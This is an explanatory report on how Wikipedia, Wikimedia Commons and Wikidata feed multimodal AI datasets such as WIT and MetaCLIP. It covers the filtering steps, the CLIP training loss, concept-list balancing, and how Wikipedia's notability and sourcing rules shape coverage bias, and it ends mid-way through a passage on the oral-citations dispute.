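# Wikipedia as a source of multimodal training and test data: coverage bias, licensing and what is left out

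## What are Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons, and why do dataset builders use them?

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia, started in 2001, that volunteers write and edit in more than 300 languages. Wikimedia Commons, started in 2004, is a shared archive of freely licensed photographs, drawings, sound and video that supplies most of the pictures in Wikipedia's articles. The nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation hosts both. Wikipedia carries no advertising and relies on donations (Pew Research Center, 2026).

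AI developers use this material to build models that handle pictures and words together. Some use the pictures with their captions, while others use the article titles as a list of things to look for in pictures from the rest of the web. Either way, what Wikipedia's volunteers choose to write about and photograph can affect what a model is trained on.

The collection is very large, and its language editions vary widely in size. Pew Research Center, using Wikimedia's data, put the total at over 66 million articles in December 2025. Wikimedia counted 348 active language editions in December 2026, each a separate Wikipedia with its own volunteers and local rules. The English edition has about 7.27 million articles, the German 3.17 million and the Māori about 8,000. Commons passed 150 million files by November 2026.

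Article counts are a poor measure of human effort, though. Bots, programs that can turn database entries into short articles, have added many articles to the Swedish edition. It has 2.63 million articles and about 4,600 active users, while the Japanese edition has 1.53 million articles and about 22,800 active users.

### How one article fits together

Half Dome is a granite peak in Yosemite National Park, California. The English Wikipedia article about it consists of text, a panel of facts such as the elevation (8,846 feet), and pictures with captions. Most of the pictures are stored on Wikimedia Commons. For these, the article's source text contains the file name, and the software fetches the file when a reader opens the page. The caption is part of the article, so an editor of the German edition can show the same photograph with a different caption in German.

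Every file on Commons has its own page. The page for Iliff's *Half Dome from Glacier Point, Yosemite NP*, a photograph from May 2013, for example, gives an English description ("Half Dome as viewed from Glacier Point, Yosemite National Park, California, United States"), the date, the camera position, the photographer's name and the licence. Below these are categories, which volunteers add, and a list of the pages that use the file, including pages in the Arabic, Asturian, Balinese, Bulgarian and German editions of Wikipedia.

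Wikidata, launched in 2012, links Wikipedia's language editions and Commons. It is a database of machine-readable facts with one item for each subject. An item has a number that starts with Q, a label and a short description in any number of languages, and links to the article on that subject in each edition that has one. It also has statements, which pair a property with a value, such as "elevation" with a height in metres. A program can use the numbers to tell apart subjects with the same name, such as the singer Elvis Presley (Q303) and the singer's first album, also labelled "Elvis Presley" (Q610926). On Commons, volunteers can enter the Wikidata items for whatever a picture shows in a "depicts" field on its file page. A program can then start from one photograph and find the name of its subject in dozens of languages.

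These links don't always mean that the photograph shows the article's subject. The list on the page for Iliff's photograph of Half Dome includes the English articles on Mount Whitney, a different mountain, and the town of Paradise, California. The photograph probably decorates a box of links about the Sierra Nevada at the foot of those articles. A program that paired every picture with the title of each article it appears in would label this one as Mount Whitney.

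### Image-text pairs and what a model does with them

A multimodal dataset combines more than one kind of data, here mostly images and text. Its usual unit is the image-text pair, which is one image with one piece of text attached. A single picture on Wikipedia can supply several pairs. *WIT* (Srinivasan, Raman and colleagues, 2021), which presents Google's Wikipedia-based Image Text dataset, also uses Half Dome as its example. The picture had the caption "Sunset over Half Dome from Glacier Point" in the copied article, and a longer description, still on the file page, came from Commons. The dataset keeps the wording from when its builders copied the page, but captions on Wikipedia change. By late 2026, the article had a lead picture with the caption "Half Dome seen from Glacier Point".

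Many vision-language models, meaning models that process images and text together, learn from such pairs in the way that OpenAI's CLIP made popular in 2021. CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, the other turns a text into a list of the same length, and the cosine of the angle between the two lists serves as a score for how well image and text match. Training takes a batch of n pairs and computes the score of every image with every text, which gives a table of n × n scores. It then adjusts both networks so that each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other n − 1. If s(i, j) is the score of image i with text j, the loss for image i is

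−log [ exp(s(i, i)/t) / (exp(s(i, 1)/t) + … + exp(s(i, n)/t)) ]

where t, the "temperature", sets how much small differences in score count. Srinivasan and colleagues trained a model of this two-network kind on their dataset, and applied the loss along the rows of the table. CLIP applies it down the columns as well, so that each caption must also find its image.

In an invented batch of three pairs with t = 0.1, suppose the photograph of Half Dome scores 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 with the other two. The fraction inside the brackets is then about 0.67 and the loss about 0.41. If training raises the first score to 0.5 and the others stay the same, the fraction rises to 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.07.

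During this training, the model learns what a picture shows only from its caption and the contrast with other captions in the batch, without a separate label such as "mountain". Afterwards, a user can write several candidate descriptions, score a new picture against each and take the best match, without training the model for that particular task. The wording of the captions therefore matters a great deal. If a name never occurs in them, the model can't directly connect it with an appearance, although it may still match the picture through descriptive words such as "granite" and "cliff".

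### What builders used before, and what Wikipedia offered

Before Wikipedia-based collections, dataset builders mostly got captions in one of two ways, according to Srinivasan and colleagues. One was to pay people to write them, as was done for Flickr30K (roughly 32,000 images and 158,000 captions) and MS-COCO (about 330,000 images and 1.5 million captions). These captions were clean but expensive, and each additional language required paying for more writing. Only a handful of German, French, Czech, Japanese and Chinese versions existed.

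The cheaper way was to collect text that was already on the web. Conceptual Captions, with about 3.3 million image-text pairs, relies on alt text, the usually invisible image description that a web page can provide for people who use screen readers. Much alt text is useless for training, so dataset builders need elaborate rules to filter it. As of 2021, they had made those rules work only for English.

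Dataset builders turned to Wikipedia for text that people had already written and checked, at a scale closer to that of the web. Its editors write captions for readers and correct one another's mistakes. Srinivasan and colleagues still had to discard many uninformative image-text pairs, but they started from better material than a general crawl of the web provides.

The number of languages attracted them at least as much. They started with about 124 million pages in 279 languages. Because editions share pictures through Commons, one photograph often comes with captions in several languages, and nobody had to be hired to write them. The captions also tend to name particular things. A paid annotator who has never been to Yosemite may well describe a photograph of Half Dome as "a large grey rock at sunset", whereas a Wikipedia editor writes "Half Dome", and Wikidata can be used to identify which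 Half Dome that is.

Dataset builders also use Commons for legal reasons. It accepts only works that are out of copyright or under a free licence, which lets anyone reuse and change the work, including for profit. Builders therefore do not need to negotiate with each photographer, although most free licences carry conditions. Iliff's licence requires credit, and adaptations must carry the same or a compatible licence. Some language editions of Wikipedia also host non-free pictures locally, under exceptions such as fair use, but Commons does not accept them.

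Finally, the material is easy to get. The Foundation publishes the text of every edition and all of Wikidata as free bulk downloads, known as dumps, so dataset builders do not have to visit millions of pages one at a time.

### How AI companies get the material in 2026

The dumps remain free, and a company can also use a dataset that someone else has extracted or get Wikipedia's pages from a general crawl of the web. Many companies run their own programs to copy pages and pictures directly. Pictures are large files, and automated downloading for AI training increased Commons' bandwidth use by 50% between January 2024 and spring 2025.

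Large users can now pay Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial service, to deliver content at high volume. The content itself stays free for everyone, as Malay Mail's *From free to fee?* (2026) explains. The service started in 2021 with Google as its first paying customer, according to Tarkowski and Valdelli's *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (2026). In January 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners for the first time, alongside Google and several smaller firms. The Foundation has also begun to slow down certain scrapers, according to the July news report *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026), so heavy users are now under some pressure to reach an agreement with it.

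In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) grant that paid delivery deals make sense as a way to recover costs, but they object that a few rich firms turn the work of volunteers into private models worth billions.

A fall in readership could also affect the data itself. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that search engines supplied 48% of Wikipedia's human traffic in 2022 and 36% in 2025. Some readers become editors or donors, so if fewer people arrive, fewer may write the missing articles and take the missing photographs. This link to contributions is a reasonable guess rather than a measured effect.

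### Coverage bias, and three questions to keep apart

Coverage bias is a systematic difference between what a source covers and a stated baseline, and its size depends on the baseline chosen. Suppose a region has 20% of the world's people, 10% of its named mountains, and 5% of Wikipedia's articles on mountains. The region has a quarter of the articles expected from its share of the population, and half of those expected from its share of mountains. If 5% of the world's books and newspaper reports about mountains deal with the region, it has no shortfall relative to published sources.

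Wikipedia requires its articles to rest on published sources, so an editor might reasonably defend that last baseline. But published sources are unevenly spread, and an encyclopedia that follows them faithfully can still give a lopsided picture of the world. Tarkowski and Valdelli argue that the requirement favoured sources from the richer countries of the Global North from the start, because the early web made those the easiest to cite.

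Discussions of bias in Wikipedia-based datasets often conflate what Wikipedia covers, what a dataset keeps from it, and what a model learns from the dataset. A finding about one of these does not necessarily apply to the others.

Turning Wikipedia into a dataset can remove a great deal of material. Srinivasan and colleagues began with those 279 languages and ended with 108, partly because they dropped every language that supplied fewer than about 12,000 examples. A small edition may have a good illustrated article on a local festival, but the dataset will leave it out. The builders' decision causes this gap, and Wikipedia's volunteers could not close it by improving that one article.

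Later steps in building a dataset can widen or narrow a skew. Suppose, hypothetically, that Commons has 1,000 usable pictures of subject A and 100 of subject B, a ratio of 10 to 1. If a filter keeps half of the A pictures and a fifth of the B pictures, 500 and 20 remain, and the ratio grows to 25 to 1. If the builders then add 10,000 pictures of A and 2,000 of B from the wider web, the ratio drops to about 5 to 1. Because of such changes, a count of Wikipedia articles is weak evidence about a training set that mixes many sources.

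Even an exact count of the training pairs would not show how well the model recognises B. If each extra example helps less than the one before, a model trained on 2,020 pictures of B might recognise it almost as well as A. If most of the 2,020 are copies of the same few photographs, or their captions leave out the name, it might hardly recognise B at all. Finding out requires testing the trained model on pictures of B that were not in the training set.

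## How does Wikipedia get into multimodal datasets?

Dataset builders either extract Wikipedia's pictures and captions or use its words and titles as a list of concepts for choosing pictures from the rest of the web. Extraction misses any picture that Wikipedia doesn't have, but a concept list can bring in pictures from any website, as long as their captions contain a listed term.

### Extraction: how Google built WIT

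Researchers began extracting pictures and text from Wikipedia before CLIP. *TextTopicNet* (2018), an early example, started from the 5.6 million articles that the English Wikipedia had at the time. It kept articles with at least 50 words and at least one picture, and discarded small pictures and every file format except JPG. That left 4.2 million pictures from 1.7 million articles, so about 70% of the articles contributed nothing. It paired each picture with the whole article. A model can learn from this that a picture belongs with articles about warfare or botany, but not which of the many things in the article the picture shows.

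Three years later, Google's WIT used text specific to each picture. Srinivasan and colleagues ran a program over Wikipedia's content pages, about 124 million in 279 languages, leaving out discussion pages and the like. For every picture on every page, the program stored one entry with the picture, any text about it, and context such as the page title and the surrounding section. A photograph that appears in 40 articles therefore produces 40 entries. This first pass gave about 150 million entries.

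An entry can have up to three texts about the picture itself. The caption is specific to the article and tends to be the most relevant. The file description comes from the picture's page on Commons and is the same wherever the picture appears, so it may be in a different language from the article, or in several languages. Alt text on Wikipedia was usually just the name of the image file.

| Text | Entries with it before filtering | Entries with it in WIT | Share left |
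|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | about 24 million | 17.2 million | 72% |
| File description | over 138 million | 35.2 million | 25% |
| Alt text | over 121 million | 5.4 million | 4% |
| Any | about 150 million | 37.6 million | 25% |

More than half of WIT's final entries, about 20 million, have no caption from an article. Their text is mostly the file description, which typically comes from whoever uploaded the picture. Among the 35.2 million file descriptions, there are only 10.9 million different ones, because a description is repeated each time its picture is used. WIT therefore consists only partly of captions that encyclopedia editors wrote and checked.

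### What the filters remove

The program filtered out uninformative text. It dropped very short texts of any kind, as well as alt text containing strings such as ".jpg", "icon" or "stub", which mark file names and placeholders. It accepted file descriptions and alt text only for JPG and PNG pictures, because Srinivasan and colleagues found them almost always useless for other formats. An animated diagram in GIF format could stay only if it had a caption.

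The program also dropped uncaptioned pictures from the closing sections of a page, such as the bibliography and external links, where pictures are often decorative. This rule would probably remove the photograph of Half Dome at the foot of the article on Mount Whitney.

Each picture also had to be at least 100 pixels wide and high, which removes most icons. Its licence had to permit research use, as Creative Commons licences do. This rules out many of the non-free pictures that some editions host locally, such as film posters.

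Maps were also removed. Many articles about villages show a map of the whole country with a dot marking the village, and the software often draws the dot on a blank map shared by thousands of other articles. The image file then shows nothing specific to the village, and a model trained on it would connect the village's name with the outline of the country. Removing such maps makes sense, but if a village's article has no other picture, it also removes the village from the dataset.

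Flags, logos and insignia caused a similar problem because they appear on many pages that have little to do with them. A national flag may appear next to the name of every athlete in a table of results. Srinivasan and colleagues kept only a small sample of these frequent pairs so they wouldn't dominate the dataset.

A further filter removed pornographic, violent and profane material, which made up less than 0.2% of entries. The builders also dropped every language with fewer than about 12,000 entries. This left 37.6 million entries with 11.5 million distinct images in 108 languages. They split these into a training part and two much smaller parts for testing, and made sure that no image occurs in more than one part.

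Srinivasan and colleagues don't report how many entries most of the filters removed, but the counts in the table allow a rough inference. The filters removed about 7 million captions, although the only text rule that applied to captions was the minimum length. Most of that loss therefore probably comes from the filters on pictures, licences and languages, and many of the removed captions may have been good.

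### How multilingual WIT really is

Less than a sixth of WIT is English, which is unusual for a dataset of its time. Nine languages have more than a million entries each, while 38 have fewer than 50,000. Because Wikipedia's language editions share pictures, 3.1 million of the images have text in more than one language. The WIT paper estimates that these images could supply over 50 million pairs of descriptions, each pair describing the same image in two languages.

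The number of entries can be misleading about how well WIT covers a language, though. Cebuano is a language of the Philippines, and a bot wrote most of its Wikipedia. WIT's training set has 273,344 Cebuano entries, but only 3,830 of them have a caption. Bengali has about a third as many entries (92,497) but about 13 times as many with captions (51,035). Nearly all the Cebuano entries rely on file descriptions, and much of that text is probably not in Cebuano.

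The same issue affects the minimum size, which is 12,000. Central Kurdish passes with 15,424 training entries, 8,811 of which have captions. Chechen passes with 54,669, but only 2,983 of those have captions. A minimum based on captions would have put Central Kurdish ahead of Chechen, and might have let in some editions with few but carefully illustrated articles.

### The quality check

Srinivasan and colleagues had paid raters check whether the texts fit the pictures in about 4,400 randomly chosen examples. Roughly 3,000 were in English and the rest in German, French, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and Hindi. The raters saw the picture and the page title, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the caption and the file description described the picture. Three people rated each example, and the majority answer counted.

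The answer was "yes" for 92.2% of English captions and "no" for 3.3%. For the other six languages together, it was "yes" for 94.1% and "no" for 2.9%. File descriptions did about as well, with slightly more failures outside English (6.2%). When the raters also considered the page description, "yes" rose to 98.7% in English and 96.6% elsewhere. This makes sense, since a caption like "The east face in winter" is hard to judge without knowing which mountain the article is about.

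This is good evidence that text and picture belong together in the larger languages, but weak evidence for the small ones. Hindi, with 100 examples, was the smallest language in the check and ranks 65th in size, so nobody rated examples from the 43 languages below it. The raters also saw only examples whose file description was in a language they knew well. This excludes entries with the article in one language and the description in another, which probably make up most of the Cebuano part. The check also can't detect missing subjects, because raters can judge only the entries they are shown.

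### Later extracted datasets

Several later datasets reuse WIT or return to the same pages. Google's WikiWeb2M (2023) restores the full text and structure of about two million English articles, so a model can learn from pictures where they appear on the page. AToMiC (2023), a collection for testing how well programs match pictures with article sections, also builds on WIT. PD12M (2024) takes public-domain pictures from Commons and other archives and replaces the existing descriptions with model-generated captions. Its pictures still depend on what people uploaded to Commons, and the names in its captions depend on what the model can recognise.

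WIT remains a standard reference. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of vision-language models, gives it as the main example of training data beyond English web photographs. According to the survey, builders often combine very large web collections with smaller, more carefully chosen datasets that add languages or subjects. WIT may be a small part of such a mixture but still provide much of the training data in some languages.

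### The concept list behind CLIP

Extraction from Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons can't supply the largest training sets, because Commons has only about 150 million files. CLIP used 400 million image-text pairs in 2021, and Meta selected about 5 billion for a successor in 2025. Builders who want billions of pairs have to take most of them from other websites, where much of the text is junk, so they need a rule for choosing which pairs to keep.

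OpenAI based its rule largely on Wikipedia. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, explain that they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and included up to 20,000 pairs for each query. The queries came from the English Wikipedia and from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. OpenAI released neither the list nor the dataset. (Its name for the dataset, WebImageText, has the same initials as Google's WIT, but the two are unrelated.)

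Most of what outsiders know about the method comes from MetaCLIP, a reconstruction led by researchers at Meta. In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) followed OpenAI's short description as closely as they could and estimated the missing details. Their concept list, which they call "metadata", has exactly 500,000 entries.

| Source | Entries | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Single words in the English Wikipedia | 251,465 | at least 100 occurrences |
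| Word pairs in the English Wikipedia | 100,646 | strong association |
| WordNet | 86,654 | all sets of synonyms |
| Titles of English Wikipedia articles | 61,235 | enough page views |

Wikipedia is thus the source of 413,346 entries, or 83%. For the word pairs, the measure of association is pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words a and b occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

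PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the frequency of the pair, and p(a) and p(b) are the frequencies of the separate words. "Of the" is a very common pair, but it scores low because "of" and "the" are each so common on their own. A name such as "Kuala Lumpur" scores high because "Lumpur" rarely occurs without "Kuala". Xu and colleagues set the cut-off at 30, which gave them about 100,000 pairs.

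Xu and colleagues then filled the remaining places on the list with article titles. OpenAI had ranked titles by search volume, but they couldn't find those figures and used page views on 26 randomly chosen days between 2018 and 2022 instead. The 61,235 titles are less than 1% of the English edition's articles, although many other titles are already on the list as words or word pairs.

Having an article is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a place on the list. A one-word name needs only 100 occurrences in the English Wikipedia, which may all be in articles about other subjects. A name of three or more words can normally get in only as a title or through WordNet, so in most cases it needs an article that many people read. The long name of a little-known festival may be absent even if the festival has an excellent article.

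### Matching and balancing

Xu and colleagues applied the list to Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A program searched the text of each image-text pair for any of the list's 500,000 entries and discarded pairs without a match. About half of the English pairs passed, leaving 1.6 billion pairs with 5.6 billion matches, an average of 3.5 per text.

The matches were very uneven. "Of" had 120 million, "in" had 107 million and "photo" had 54 million, while "Kunta Kinte", the hero of the novel *Roots*, had 201. About 3% of the list, or 16,000 entries, accounted for 94.5% of all matches. Another 114,000 entries had no matches. Wikipedia or WordNet covers these concepts, but no English caption in the pool mentioned them, so listing them could not add images to the dataset.

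Balancing reduces this unevenness. It uses a threshold t, which was 20,000 for CLIP. Entries with fewer than t matches are tail concepts, and the program keeps every pair that contains one. Entries with more matches are head concepts, and each one gives a pair only a probability of t/count of staying in. Both cases fit into one formula:

p = min(1, t / count)

The program makes a separate random draw for each entry that a text contains, and keeps the pair if any of the draws succeeds. With k matching entries, the probability of keeping the pair is

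1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

so a text with many entries, or with a single rare one, has a good chance. Of the 54 million pairs with the word "photo", only about 20,000 get in because of that word. Others get in because the same text also contains something rarer. After balancing, about 400 million of the 1.6 billion pairs remained.

An invented example shows how much a single entry can matter. Suppose a dish, X, appears in 500 captions, all reading "a bowl of X", and "bowl" has 2,000,000 matches. If X is not on the list, "bowl" gives each pair a 20,000/2,000,000, or 1%, chance of being kept, so about 5 of the 500 pairs are kept. ("A" and "of" are also on the list, but they are so common that together they add only about 0.3 of a pair.) If X is on the list, its 500 matches are well below the threshold, so all 500 pairs are kept.

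The web contains the same 500 pictures either way, but with one extra entry in the list, the model trains on a hundred times as many of them.

This is close to the worst case, because the captions contain nothing else useful. If they all also named a town with 40,000 matches, the town's name alone would give each pair a 50% chance of being kept, and about 250 pairs would remain without X on the list. A gap in the list therefore most affects subjects whose captions are short and made up of common words. Pictures with detailed captions are often kept anyway.

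### How much difference the list makes

Xu and colleagues trained the same small model on different selections from Common Crawl, with the same amount of training each time, and tested it on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. With unselected pairs in all languages, the model classified 54.1% of the photographs correctly. English pairs alone gave 57.4%, pairs that matched the list gave 60.8%, and matched pairs with balancing gave 65.5%. OpenAI's data gave 63.4%.

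More data did not make up for the lack of balancing. When Xu and colleagues trained on all 1.6 billion matched pairs, four times as many as in the balanced set, accuracy was only 61.9%. They also had people rate how well text and image fit together in 100 pairs from the balanced data and 100 from the unbalanced data. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score was 4.41 with balancing and 3.72 without.

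However, ImageNet is a favourable test for this method because its categories come from WordNet, and the concept list includes all of WordNet. Balancing raised the average across 26 tests from 56.6% to 58.2%, a smaller gain than on ImageNet alone.

The results also show that a model can learn to recognise categories whose full names are not on the list. One of the 26 tests has 196 types of car, and none of their full names matched an entry, but a larger MetaCLIP model still got 84.7% right. In a test with 200 species of bird, one name matched, and the model got 75.9% right. This is probably because parts of these names are on the list, and because people who post pictures of cars and birds tend to write detailed captions.

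Rare concepts seem to benefit from extra examples. Xu and colleagues drew two sets from a larger pool, one of 1 billion pairs with t at 20,000 and another of 2.5 billion with t at 170,000. The smaller set gives rare concepts more weight. A model trained on it did better than one trained on the larger set on birds (83.1% against 80.1%) and flowers (84.7% against 81.8%), while the averages over all tests were nearly equal.

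None of these experiments compares Wikipedia with another good source of concepts. Xu and colleagues came closest when they tried replacing Wikipedia and WordNet with a list of the 500,000 most frequent terms in the web captions themselves. They abandoned the list because the rarer terms included many misspellings and the results looked worse, but they give no scores. This supports using some edited source. An encyclopedia with fewer gaps seems likely to give a better model for the subjects in those gaps, but the experiments don't test that.

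### Where the list has an indirect influence

Wikipedia's vocabulary also affects datasets whose builders never used the concept list. LAION, a nonprofit that publishes very large open datasets, kept only image-text pairs that OpenAI's CLIP model scored as a good match. OpenAI had trained CLIP on data selected with that list. If the data contained few pictures of a dish, CLIP may give a correct caption a low score, and the pair is then left out of the new dataset too. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes filtering with CLIP as common practice.

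Even models that learn from images without any text can depend on the list. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) reports on models trained on 2 billion images from MetaCLIP's collection. The captions were not used in training, but they had determined which images were in the collection.

Meta uses this line of work widely. In *MetaCLIP*, a talk about the project, Yih (2026) included a diagram of it as a foundation for Meta's research and products, including the language model Llama 3, the image-segmentation model SAM 3 and the video generator MovieGen. The diagram does not show which data went into which system, so it is evidence of how widely Meta uses the method, but not of any particular effect on those models.

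Builders can also avoid Wikipedia entirely. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* describes a dataset of 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, from which the builders removed only harmful images and personal information. They did not use a concept list or quality filter, so whatever is overrepresented online stays overrepresented in the dataset.

### Separate lists for 329 language editions

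The original MetaCLIP used an English list and discarded all captions in other languages, more than half of the total. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to the rest of the web. The team took single words, word pairs and titles from 329 language editions of Wikipedia, and added WordNets in 31 languages. Some languages, such as Thai, Khmer and Japanese, don't put spaces between words, so the team used tools from local developers to separate them.

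Each language has its own list. A program identifies a caption's language, then searches the caption only for entries from that language's list. This avoids false matches between languages, such as matching the German word "mit" ("with") to MIT, the American university.

A single threshold would not work for all these lists because the amount of text differs so much between languages. Chuang and colleagues found that tail concepts accounted for about 6% of all matches in the English data, in both the 400-million-pair and 2.5-billion-pair sets, so they kept that share constant. For each language, the program sorts the entries from rarest to most common, adds up their matches until it reaches 6% of the total, and uses the match count of the entry at that point as the threshold.

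Suppose captions in some language produce 10 million matches. The program adds up the matches for each entry, starting with the rarest, until the total reaches 600,000. The entry at that point has 900 matches, so t is 900. A common word with 90,000 matches then gives a pair a 1% chance of being kept. With the English threshold of 170,000, the same word would count as a tail concept, so the program would keep every pair that contains it, and common words would far outnumber rare ones.

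Chuang and colleagues tested these choices on a small model. It scored 61.1% on ImageNet in English when each language had its own list but all used the English threshold, and 64.7% when each language also had its own threshold. The multilingual scores barely changed. Accuracy stayed at 31.5% on a version of ImageNet with labels in many languages, and went from 46.5% to 46.6% on questions in local languages about pictures from around the world. Separate thresholds clearly limit the damage to English, but these results are weak evidence that they help the other languages.

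The final set has about 5 billion pairs, of which Chuang and colleagues count roughly 2 billion as English. A smaller model did slightly worse on ImageNet when trained on the worldwide data than on the English data alone (78.8% against 79.5%), even though it saw the same number of English pairs both times. A larger model improved from 80.4% to 81.3%. Builders who want a small model for English-speaking users therefore still have a reason to leave out the other languages.

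### What this still leaves to Wikipedia

The new method depends on Wikipedia even more than the old one in one respect. WordNet provided 17% of the English list, and many of the words on that list would be there without Wikipedia. About 300 of the 329 editions had no WordNet to add, so their lists come from Wikipedia alone.

The size of an edition also limits how many words and titles it can supply. According to Yih, the builders took the most frequent 10% of an edition's single words, up to about 251,000, and the top 76% of its titles by page views, up to about 61,000. If the title rule covers all articles in an edition, the upper limit takes effect at about 80,000 articles. Above that size, titles on subjects that few people look up tend to be left out. Smaller editions get about three quarters of their titles in, whether or not they are popular, but have few to begin with. The Māori edition,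 with about 8,000 articles, would supply roughly 6,000. Writing a new article about a local dish in a small edition could therefore directly affect the next version of the list, whereas a new article in English would also need a large readership.

The frequent words in a Wikipedia edition can also reflect how its articles were written. If a bot wrote most of them from a database of species or places, the words in its templates will be among the most frequent, whether or not people use them in captions.

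Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have no Wikipedia and so no list of their own. Others have a Wikipedia, but the program that identifies a caption's language doesn't recognise them, so Chuang and colleagues put their lists into a common group called "other". Captions of two or three words are also hard to assign to a language, particularly if a much larger language uses similar words. If the program guesses wrong, the caption is checked for entries from the wrong list.

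Separate lists also do little for English captions about the rest of the world. Suppose a dish, X, has a popular article in its home country's language but none in English. A caption in that language matches the entry for X and stays in the dataset. A tourist's photograph captioned "a bowl of X" is checked against the English list. Unless X is on that list too, about 99 in 100 such photographs are still dropped.

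## Which subjects and pictures do Wikipedia's own rules keep out?

A picture must meet several conditions to enter a dataset extracted from Wikipedia. Someone outside Wikipedia must have published something about its subject, and a volunteer must have covered that subject in an article. Someone must have photographed the subject and released the picture under a free licence, and nobody else can hold a copyright in what it shows. An editor must then place the picture on the page, and it must pass the dataset builders' filters.

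Modest disadvantages at each gate multiply. Suppose subjects must pass four gates, and type A subjects pass each one 80% of the time while type B subjects pass 60% of the time. About 41% of A subjects then reach the dataset, but only 13% of B subjects. B subjects are three quarters as likely as A subjects to pass any one gate, but less than a third as likely to pass all four. Raising B's pass rate to 80% at one gate would increase the share of B subjects that reach the dataset to only 17%.

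### Notability and published sources

English Wikipedia's notability guideline sets the test for whether a subject may have its own article. Editors presume that a subject qualifies if it "has received significant coverage in reliable sources that are independent of the subject", and fame or importance alone is not enough.

Coverage is significant if it deals with the subject directly and in detail. A book-length history of IBM qualifies, but a newspaper's passing remark that Bill Clinton played in a school jazz band called Three Blind Mice is not significant coverage of the band. Sources must also be independent of the subject, which excludes press releases, autobiographies and the subject's own website. Editors generally expect more than one source, and they usually count several publications by the same author or organisation as one.

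The sources can be in any language and don't have to be online, so under the rules a Hindi newspaper is as good as an English one. A common criticism, which *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (2020) mentions as a hypothesis, is that some subjects struggle to qualify because English sources are lacking. Once another editor has challenged an article, claiming that sources must exist somewhere rarely saves it. Someone has to find them, which is hard when they are in, for example, a magazine in an unindexed archive.

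The test also delays articles on recent subjects. The guideline calls Wikipedia a "lagging indicator" because a subject must first get attention elsewhere, and a short burst of news is often not enough. A dish that became popular last year may have thousands of photographs online but still no article.

The rules are easier to meet for some kinds of subject. Editors normally accept an article on any legally recognised, inhabited place, even if little has been written about it. A village may therefore have an article while its yearly festival and children's games do not.

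Subjects that are not notable enough for their own article can still appear in other articles, because the notability rule does not apply to an article's contents. For example, an editor may add a paragraph and a photograph of a local festival to the article on the village. An extraction program would then store the photograph under the village's name, and only the caption could connect it with the festival.

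Editors have practical reasons for the test. Without detailed coverage, they could write only a few sentences about a subject. Requiring reliable sources helps keep out gossip and hoaxes, and requiring independent ones keeps companies from using articles as advertisements. These reasons matter to dataset builders too, because a looser rule would bring in more subjects but also more invented ones, with captions that present them as real.

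### Verifiability and original research

Wikipedia's verifiability policy applies to everything in an article, including captions. Readers must be able to check that the information comes from a reliable published source. Editors may not add unpublished information, even if they are certain it is true.

"Published" has a broad meaning that includes documents in a public archive and even the inscription on a tombstone, since anyone can go and read them. It excludes what the older residents of a village know about a ritual if they have only passed it on by speaking. Wikipedia also bans original research, so an editor can't interview the residents and cite the notes, or combine several sources to reach a conclusion that none of them contains.

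Suppose a volunteer photographs the ritual and knows the name and purpose of every object in the picture. If no publication explains them, another editor may remove those details from the caption and leave something like "A ritual in the village". A model trained on the photograph can then no longer learn from the caption what the objects are called.

In practice, the policy requires editors to cite a source only for quotations, contentious statements about people, and material that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, so many plain captions have no citation. File descriptions on Commons, which supply most of the text in WIT, don't fall under the policy. The sourcing rules therefore probably affect which subjects get articles more than they affect the wording in datasets.

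Critics object to the preference for print itself. *Wikipedia's Enlightenment Problem* traces verifiability to the print culture of the European Enlightenment and argues that it leaves out much of what oral cultures know. The Centre for Internet & Society's *People are Knowledge*, a page about a documentary film on this problem, reports that in 2005 the United Kingdom produced one book for every 372 people, South Africa one for every 7,869, and India one for every 11,371.

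Those ratios somewhat overstate the difficulty for India. A subject needs a few good sources, whatever the country's population, and India's total of 97,000 books was more than half of Britain's 161,000. South Africa's total was only 6,100. The language and subject of the books matter more than their number. According to the Centre, Indian scholars published very little in languages other than English, and most South African languages had only recently begun to have a publishing tradition.

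### The dispute over oral citations

In 2011, the Wikimedia Foundation funded an experiment in using interviews as sources. Achal Prabhala, a member of its advisory board, worked with editors of the Hindi, Malayalam and Northern Sotho editions. They interviewed people about local customs, in person in the South African village of Ga-Sebotlane and by telephone in the Indian city of Kannur. They put the recordings and transcripts on Commons and cited them in new articles.

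Heather Ford, in *Ethnographies of the Digitally Dispossessed*, follows what happened to one of these articles, about surr, a game that children in the villages of northern India used to play on empty fields. Two teams of four play on a rectangle divided into quarters. The attackers start in one quarter and try to reach the others without a defender touching them. The article's description of the game came from interviews with two Indian public servants who had played it.

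Many editors of the English edition rejected the interviews. On the page where editors discuss the reliability of sources, one called the person interviewed "simply a layperson" who had played "a game of unknown notability". Another objected that Prabhala was not an ethnographer. Opponents put warning labels on the article, deleted text and removed the links to the recordings.

Ziko van Dijk, a long-standing volunteer with a doctorate in history, gave a fuller argument on a Wikimedia mailing list. Van Dijk held that witnesses are very unreliable because human memory stores facts poorly, and that one person's experience may not hold for anyone else. Van Dijk concluded that someone has to collect and compare several accounts, and that this was work for scholars. Ting Chen, a former chair of the Foundation's board, replied that scholars can't pay attention to everything and that Wikipedia had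 never worked like a classic encyclopedia.

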